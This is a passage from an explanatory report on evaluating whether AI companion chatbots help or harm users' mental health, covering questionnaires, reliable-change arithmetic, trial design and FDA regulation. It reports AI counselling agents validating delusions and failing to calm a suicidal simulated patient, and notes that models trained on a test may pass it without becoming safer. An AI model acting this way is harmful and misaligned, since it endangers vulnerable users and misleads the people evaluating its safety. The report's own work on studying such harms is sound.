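| Use of human help | Whether users turn to other people more or less | Count friends and relatives as well as professionals |

Symptom scores alone could make a harmful companion look helpful. A man with social anxiety who spends his lunch hour with a chatbot instead of his colleagues may feel calmer and score lower on the GAD-7. A scale that measures how well he manages at work and with others is more likely to show that he now sees fewer people. Patients also describe getting worse as more than a rise in symptoms. *Deterioration in mental health* found that an overwhelming sense of depletion was a central part of the experience, and the researchers recommend also tracking functioning, quality of life and relationships.

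Loneliness questionnaires don't separate human companionship from AI companionship, a flaw that didn't matter before AI companions existed. The short UCLA scale asks how often people feel that they lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated from others. A woman who talks to an AI companion every evening could truthfully say that she hardly ever lacks companionship, even if she has seen nobody for a week. Researchers should also ask respondents how many people they have spent time with and who they would call in a crisis.

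The alliance questionnaire is the least useful of these measures as an outcome, because high ratings from chatbot users aren't reliably associated with improvement. Eight of its 12 questions are about goals and tasks, which someone who only wants company can't sensibly answer, and the other four would mostly measure how much that person likes the companion.

The Negative Effects Questionnaire lists bad experiences during treatment, such as sleeping worse, losing hope or feeling dependent on the treatment. For each one, people say whether it happened, how badly it affected them and whether the treatment or something else caused it. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) calls for adapting the questionnaire to AI. An adapted version could include items on hiding conversations from family, repeatedly asking the same question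 for reassurance, and grieving when an update changed the chatbot.

The question about causes is harder to adapt. People in a control group have no chatbot to attribute a bad experience to, so a trial has to compare how often each bad experience happened in the two groups, regardless of what people think caused it. Users may also fail to notice a harm. For example, someone who fell out with his sister because a chatbot always took his side may think the chatbot was the only one who understood him.

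Hours of use are a poor measure of dependence. One person may talk to a companion for an hour a day because she enjoys it, while another uses it half as much but has tried and failed to stop. Researchers could ask participants to go without the companion for three days, then record their mood, sleep and whom they turned to instead. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* also suggests asking people after a conversation how strongly they want to continue, and checking how they slept that night.

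If users of an AI companion see their doctors less often, they may be well, or they may be putting off care they need. To help tell which, researchers can look at users whose symptoms have worsened. If those users see a doctor less often than similar people without a companion, the companion may be delaying treatment.

### Three users and one average

The psychologists Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax published the usual formula for reliable change in 1991. With a standard deviation of 5.5 and a reliability of .84, the threshold for the PHQ-9 is 6.1 points (1.96 × 5.5 × √2 × √(1 − .84)). About 95% of people whose depression hasn't changed will have two scores that differ by less than that.

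PHQ-9 scores are whole numbers, so a strict reading would require a change of 7 points. England's NHS Talking Therapies services use thresholds of 6 points for the PHQ-9 and 4 for the GAD-7, according to *Blending low- and high-intensity cognitive–behavioural therapy in NHS Talking Therapies*. The table applies the NHS threshold to three invented users of an AI companion.

| User | PHQ-9 at the start | PHQ-9 after six months | Change | Result |
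|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 17 | 9 | −8 | Reliably improved |
| Beth | 12 | 8 | −4 | No reliable change |
| Carla | 8 | 15 | +7 | Reliably deteriorated |

Their average score falls from 12.3 to 10.7, so a developer could truthfully report that depression improved by 1.7 points. But Carla started with mild symptoms and now has a score that would lead many clinicians to suspect depression.

Beth's score has also fallen below the usual threshold of 10, but NHS services wouldn't count her as recovered. They require a reliable improvement and final scores below 10 on the PHQ-9 and below 8 on the GAD-7. Amir counts as recovered if his anxiety score is also below 8.

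An average can hide harm even in a large group. Suppose 8 of every 100 users get worse by 7 points when they would otherwise have improved by 1. The group's average improvement falls by only 0.64 points, a drop that a developer might attribute to chance.

Counting reliable changes can make a chatbot look harmful when most users aren't patients. Many users start with scores too low to fall by 6 points, but their scores can easily rise by 6. In a group of such people, every reliable change will be a deterioration, even if the chatbot does nothing. A control group with similar starting scores will have the same imbalance, so comparing the two groups is fair.

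Adding more questionnaires also produces more false alarms. With the 1.96 threshold, about 2.5% of people who haven't changed will appear to have deteriorated on each questionnaire. If researchers use five questionnaires with unrelated errors, about 12% of unchanged people will appear worse on at least one (1 − 0.975⁵). Researchers should therefore decide before the trial starts which questionnaire they will use for their main count of deterioration.

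### Monitoring users as therapists monitor patients

Therapists rarely predict which patients will deteriorate. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which therapists expected 3 of 550 patients to get worse, and 40 did. Routine outcome monitoring is meant to correct this. Patients fill in a short questionnaire before each session or every few sessions, and software compares their scores with the course that similar past patients followed. If a patient is doing much worse than expected, the software alerts the therapist.

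*Routine Outcome Monitoring (ROM) and Feedback* (Barkham, De Jong and colleagues, 2023) describes the Trier Treatment Navigator, a German system that finds the earlier patients who most resemble the current one and uses their scores to draw an expected recovery curve. In its example, one patient's distress crossed the warning line at the ninth session. Further questionnaires pointed to problems with motivation, the goals of therapy and the alliance, so treatment focused on those.

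Monitoring patients' progress with feedback has a small average benefit. *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out* (de Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021) pooled 58 studies, some of them not randomised, with 21,699 patients in total. Monitoring with feedback reduced symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations more than the same care without it, or about 0.8 points on the PHQ-9. Patients were also slightly less likely to drop out. Most studies measured the outcome with the same questionnaire that therapists were monitoring, which may have influenced patients' answers.

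The information and tools therapists receive seem to matter more than the monitoring itself. Among patients who were doing badly, Barkham and colleagues report an effect of 0.04 when therapists saw only raw scores and 0.12 when they also saw the expected curve. The effect was 0.36, or about 2 points on the PHQ-9, when therapists also got tools for finding out what had gone wrong. Some studies found that an alert alone didn't help, and it may demoralise people who don't know how to respond. Many therapists also ignore the information, and in one trial a third never opened a report.

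A companion developer could give the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 every two weeks to users who opt in, compare their scores with an expected curve, and ask how often they had seen other people. The questions should appear on a separate page, because a user who is fond of her companion may not want to tell it that she feels worse. Many users have few symptoms to recover from, so their expected curve would be flat, and the program would check for a rise in scores.

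If a user's scores worsened, the program would ask about recent events, support from other people and suicidal thoughts. Some research cited by Barkham and colleagues links these factors to deterioration more closely than it links the therapeutic alliance. The program could then suggest talking to a doctor or a friend and change its behaviour, for example by ending late-night conversations sooner or declining to keep answering the same worry.

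Telling people that they may be depressed doesn't seem to make many of them worse. In the trial analysed in *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening*, people took an online depression test and then got general feedback, tailored feedback or none. Six months later, depression had worsened in 4.1% of those given general feedback, 5.1% of those given tailored feedback and 6.8% of those given none, but these differences could be due to chance. At one month, though, the result for general feedback was compatible with anything from a slight fall in the risk of worsening to a fourfold rise.

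In therapy the alert goes to a therapist, but most companion users don't have one. At a November 2025 meeting of advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, the head of the company Gray Sky AI described an app in which a licensed counsellor steps in when a conversation suggests danger. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), an adviser asked how to stop companies from meeting a requirement for human intervention with too few staff. The workload could be large because, in a product with a million users whose condition hasn't changed, measurement error alone would flag about 25,000 people at each check.

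Privacy is a serious problem because a company that collects depression scores every fortnight knows when its users are most vulnerable. It could use the scores to time a subscription offer or to find out which replies keep unhappy people talking. Patients in therapy already worry about why services collect their scores, and companion users have more reason to worry. Consent should be separate from the terms of service, and users should be able to withdraw it without losing access to the companion. The company should also promise not to use the scores for advertising or to get people to use the companion more.

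*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* proposes that consenting users donate their conversations, which researchers would link to health records of hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm. Researchers would store names separately and work in secure systems. But a user who describes a divorce also reveals a great deal about a former partner who hasn't consented, so removing the user's name isn't enough to protect privacy. Users who donate may also differ from those who don't, so the records couldn't give a reliable rate of harm for all users.

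### A trial of a companion

Suppose a company wants to know whether its companion helps or harms lonely adults over a year. The choice of control group determines what the trial can show. Comparing companion users with a group that lives as usual would show the companion's overall effect. Members of that group should be free to use other AI products, since people now do. A second control group could use the same model as a plain assistant, with no personality or expressions of affection, to test whether the companion design makes a difference. A third could exchange regular messages with a volunteer, to compare the companion with human company.

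The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records advice on testing a therapy chatbot, and much of it also applies to companions. The advisers wanted stronger comparisons than a waiting list, few exclusions of participants, outcomes beyond the PHQ-9, and reports of how often the software missed signs of danger. For a version sold without a prescription, they wanted independent investigators to run high-quality trials over a substantial period.

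As in therapy trials, participants will know whether they are getting the help being tested. Researchers can record beforehand how much each person expects to benefit, then check whether those who expected more improved more. They can also compare two versions of the companion without telling anyone which is which. The people who interview participants about their symptoms shouldn't know who is in which group. Participants may accidentally reveal their group, so the interviewers should guess each person's group at the end. If they guess right much more often than chance, the blinding has failed.

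Follow-up should last between six and twelve months, because people can become attached to a companion within four weeks but their friendships may take longer to fade. Researchers need to keep contacting people who stop using the companion, including any who quit because it upset them. Health records can supply some of the missing data if participants have agreed to share them.

A company may replace a chatbot's underlying model during a year-long trial. If researchers keep participants on the original version, they may end up with good evidence about a product that is no longer available. If they allow updates, they won't know which version caused the results. They could instead randomize when each participant receives an update and, during the few weeks when both versions are in use, compare people who have the new one with people who still have the old one. This would also show how users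 react when their companion changes.

The company should supply the software and usage records, while an outside team assigns participants, collects outcomes and publishes the results whatever they are. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team built Therabot, told the FDA's advisers that developers must run continuing checks themselves because models change so fast, and that the FDA should audit how they do it. That arrangement is reasonable for routine checks, but a developer has too much at stake to judge whether its own product harms people.

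Safety monitoring creates a harder problem because it can change the outcomes a trial measures. During the Therabot trial, Jacobson's team monitored all messages in near real time and stepped in when necessary. This protected participants, but the trial therefore can't show what happens to people who use such a chatbot unsupervised. In a companion trial, researchers could step in only when someone seemed to be in immediate danger, and count every intervention as a possible harm. The FDA's advisers suggested starting with a clinician's supervision and relaxing it in stages, which seems sensible for anyone with a history of psychosis or suicide attempts.

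### How many people a trial of harm needs

Small trials can't rule out serious harm. If none of 106 users, roughly the number given Therabot in its trial, had a psychiatric emergency, the true rate could still be about 2.8%, because at that rate a group of 106 would have no emergencies about 5% of the time (0.972¹⁰⁶ ≈ 0.05). Among a million users, that rate would mean 28,000 emergencies.

Deterioration is common enough to study, but detecting a rise in it takes far more people than detecting an average benefit. About 5% of people get reliably worse during therapy for depression in trials, and *A mixed-method investigation of patient monitoring and enhanced feedback in routine practice* cites a rate of 8% in ordinary services. A trial that could reliably distinguish 5% from 8% could detect a worrying rise. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups, the number of people needed in each is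 about 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)². The 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level.

| Deterioration without the companion | With the companion | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 5% | 8% | 1,060 |
| 5% | 6% | 8,200 |

If 30% of participants don't complete the final questionnaire, the trial has to start with about 1,500 people in each group to finish with 1,060. A larger sample doesn't fix the bias that arises if the missing people are the ones who got worse. The Kai trial, one of the largest so far, had about 330 people in each group, so it could reliably have detected a rise from 5% only if the rate had reached about 11%.

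### Whether cheaper tests can replace people

A year-long trial with thousands of people is too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model. Developers would like a test that takes an afternoon, but it can substitute for a trial only if its scores predict what happens to users.

Steenstra and colleagues tested six AI agents, based on systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, in 369 counselling sessions with simulated patients who had alcohol problems. Language models played the 15 patients and tracked feelings such as hopelessness, which rose or fell with what the agent said. The researchers found dangerous behaviour by the agents, including validating delusions and failing to calm a suicidal patient.

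A developer should fix such failures before real users encounter them. But a rise in a simulated patient's hopelessness is only a language model's prediction of how a person would react. Steenstra and colleagues acknowledge that even when human actors play the patients, no study has shown that such tests can detect or predict deterioration. Developers can also make a test less useful by training models on its questions, because a model may learn to pass without becoming safer.

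In the Facilitative Interpersonal Skills task, therapists watch videos of difficult moments in therapy and respond as they would to a real client. Raters score eight skills, including empathy, persuasiveness and the ability to repair a rupture in the relationship with the client. *Effects of deliberate practice and structured feedback in psychotherapy training (DeeP)* (Berning, Sell and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which therapists' scores predicted how well their clients later did. Researchers could give chatbots the same task. However, one of the eight skills is verbal fluency, which nearly every current model has, so the test might not separate good models from bad ones as it does with therapists.

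Another shortcut is to have a language model estimate the alliance from a transcript. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested this on 793 text sessions between human counsellors and 82 clients in China. The counsellors' own ratings correlated with their clients' at between .22 and .30, depending on the part of the alliance. GPT-4o's estimates correlated more strongly, at .37 to .48, and those of a model trained for the task more strongly still. These results suggest that an AI can estimate how a client feels about the relationship somewhat more accurately than the counsellor can.

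The AI's estimate of alliance may still be a poor guide to whether clients recover. Clients' alliance ratings correlate with outcome at about .28. If the AI's estimate predicts outcome only because it reflects those ratings, its correlation with outcome would be at most about .13 (.48 × .28), which is less than 2% of the variance in outcome. The link could be even weaker for chatbots.

In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026) show that an accurate score may predict little. A language model's ratings of rapport between therapist and client agreed well with those of trained students. But across 1,573 sessions, rapport in one session didn't predict how much clients revealed in the next. The study had only 37 clients and didn't measure their symptoms.

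Researchers could validate an inexpensive test by randomly assigning users to different versions of a chatbot and checking whether the versions with the best test scores also left the fewest users worse off. They would need more than a handful of versions, because even a useless test would rank four versions correctly by chance one time in 24.

Until someone shows that simulated tests predict later harm, doing well on one is weak evidence that a model is safe, though a bad result is still a good reason to hold the model back. Short studies with real people are a useful middle step. Researchers can ask participants before and after a conversation how certain they are of a belief and whether they would consider evidence against it. Nobody has shown that these answers predict later harm either, but they come from people whom the chatbot could affect.

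### What regulators ask for

As of September 2026, no medical device on the American market used generative AI in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive. Any company that wants to sell a chatbot as a depression treatment in the US will therefore set a precedent. The FDA already regulates non-AI programs that treat mental health problems alongside usual care, and it requires their makers to validate the software, analyse its hazards, label it properly and run well-controlled clinical trials.

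In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that the agency says is neither draft nor final guidance. It proposes judging risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting autonomously, and by what could happen if someone relied on a wrong answer. Developers would test the software's competence against benchmarks and then confirm the results clinically, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*.

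*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, concludes that the FDA doesn't intend to create a separate standard of evidence for generative AI. In its discussion paper, the FDA doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk would require, but it asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitors the product closely afterwards. For mental health chatbots, that would make outcome monitoring part of the case for approval, and a company that counted only complaints would miss most deterioration in users.

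The FDA also asks how a manufacturer should detect and respond to updates when its product runs on another company's model. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, health care providers and device companies sent in hundreds of comments. Formal guidance could still be years away.

Most of the products people use for emotional support may fall outside these rules, because a medical device is a product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a condition. The chair of the 2025 advisory meeting said it would not focus on widely available AI tools. One speaker, Sneha Dave of Generation Patient, urged the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices. A psychologist from Slingshot, which makes Ash, argued that existing rules already address the risks of low-risk wellness products. The discussion paper doesn't settle which products count as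 medical devices, so a developer that markets an AI companion for companionship, without claiming to treat anything, can probably release it without showing the FDA evidence of its effects on users.
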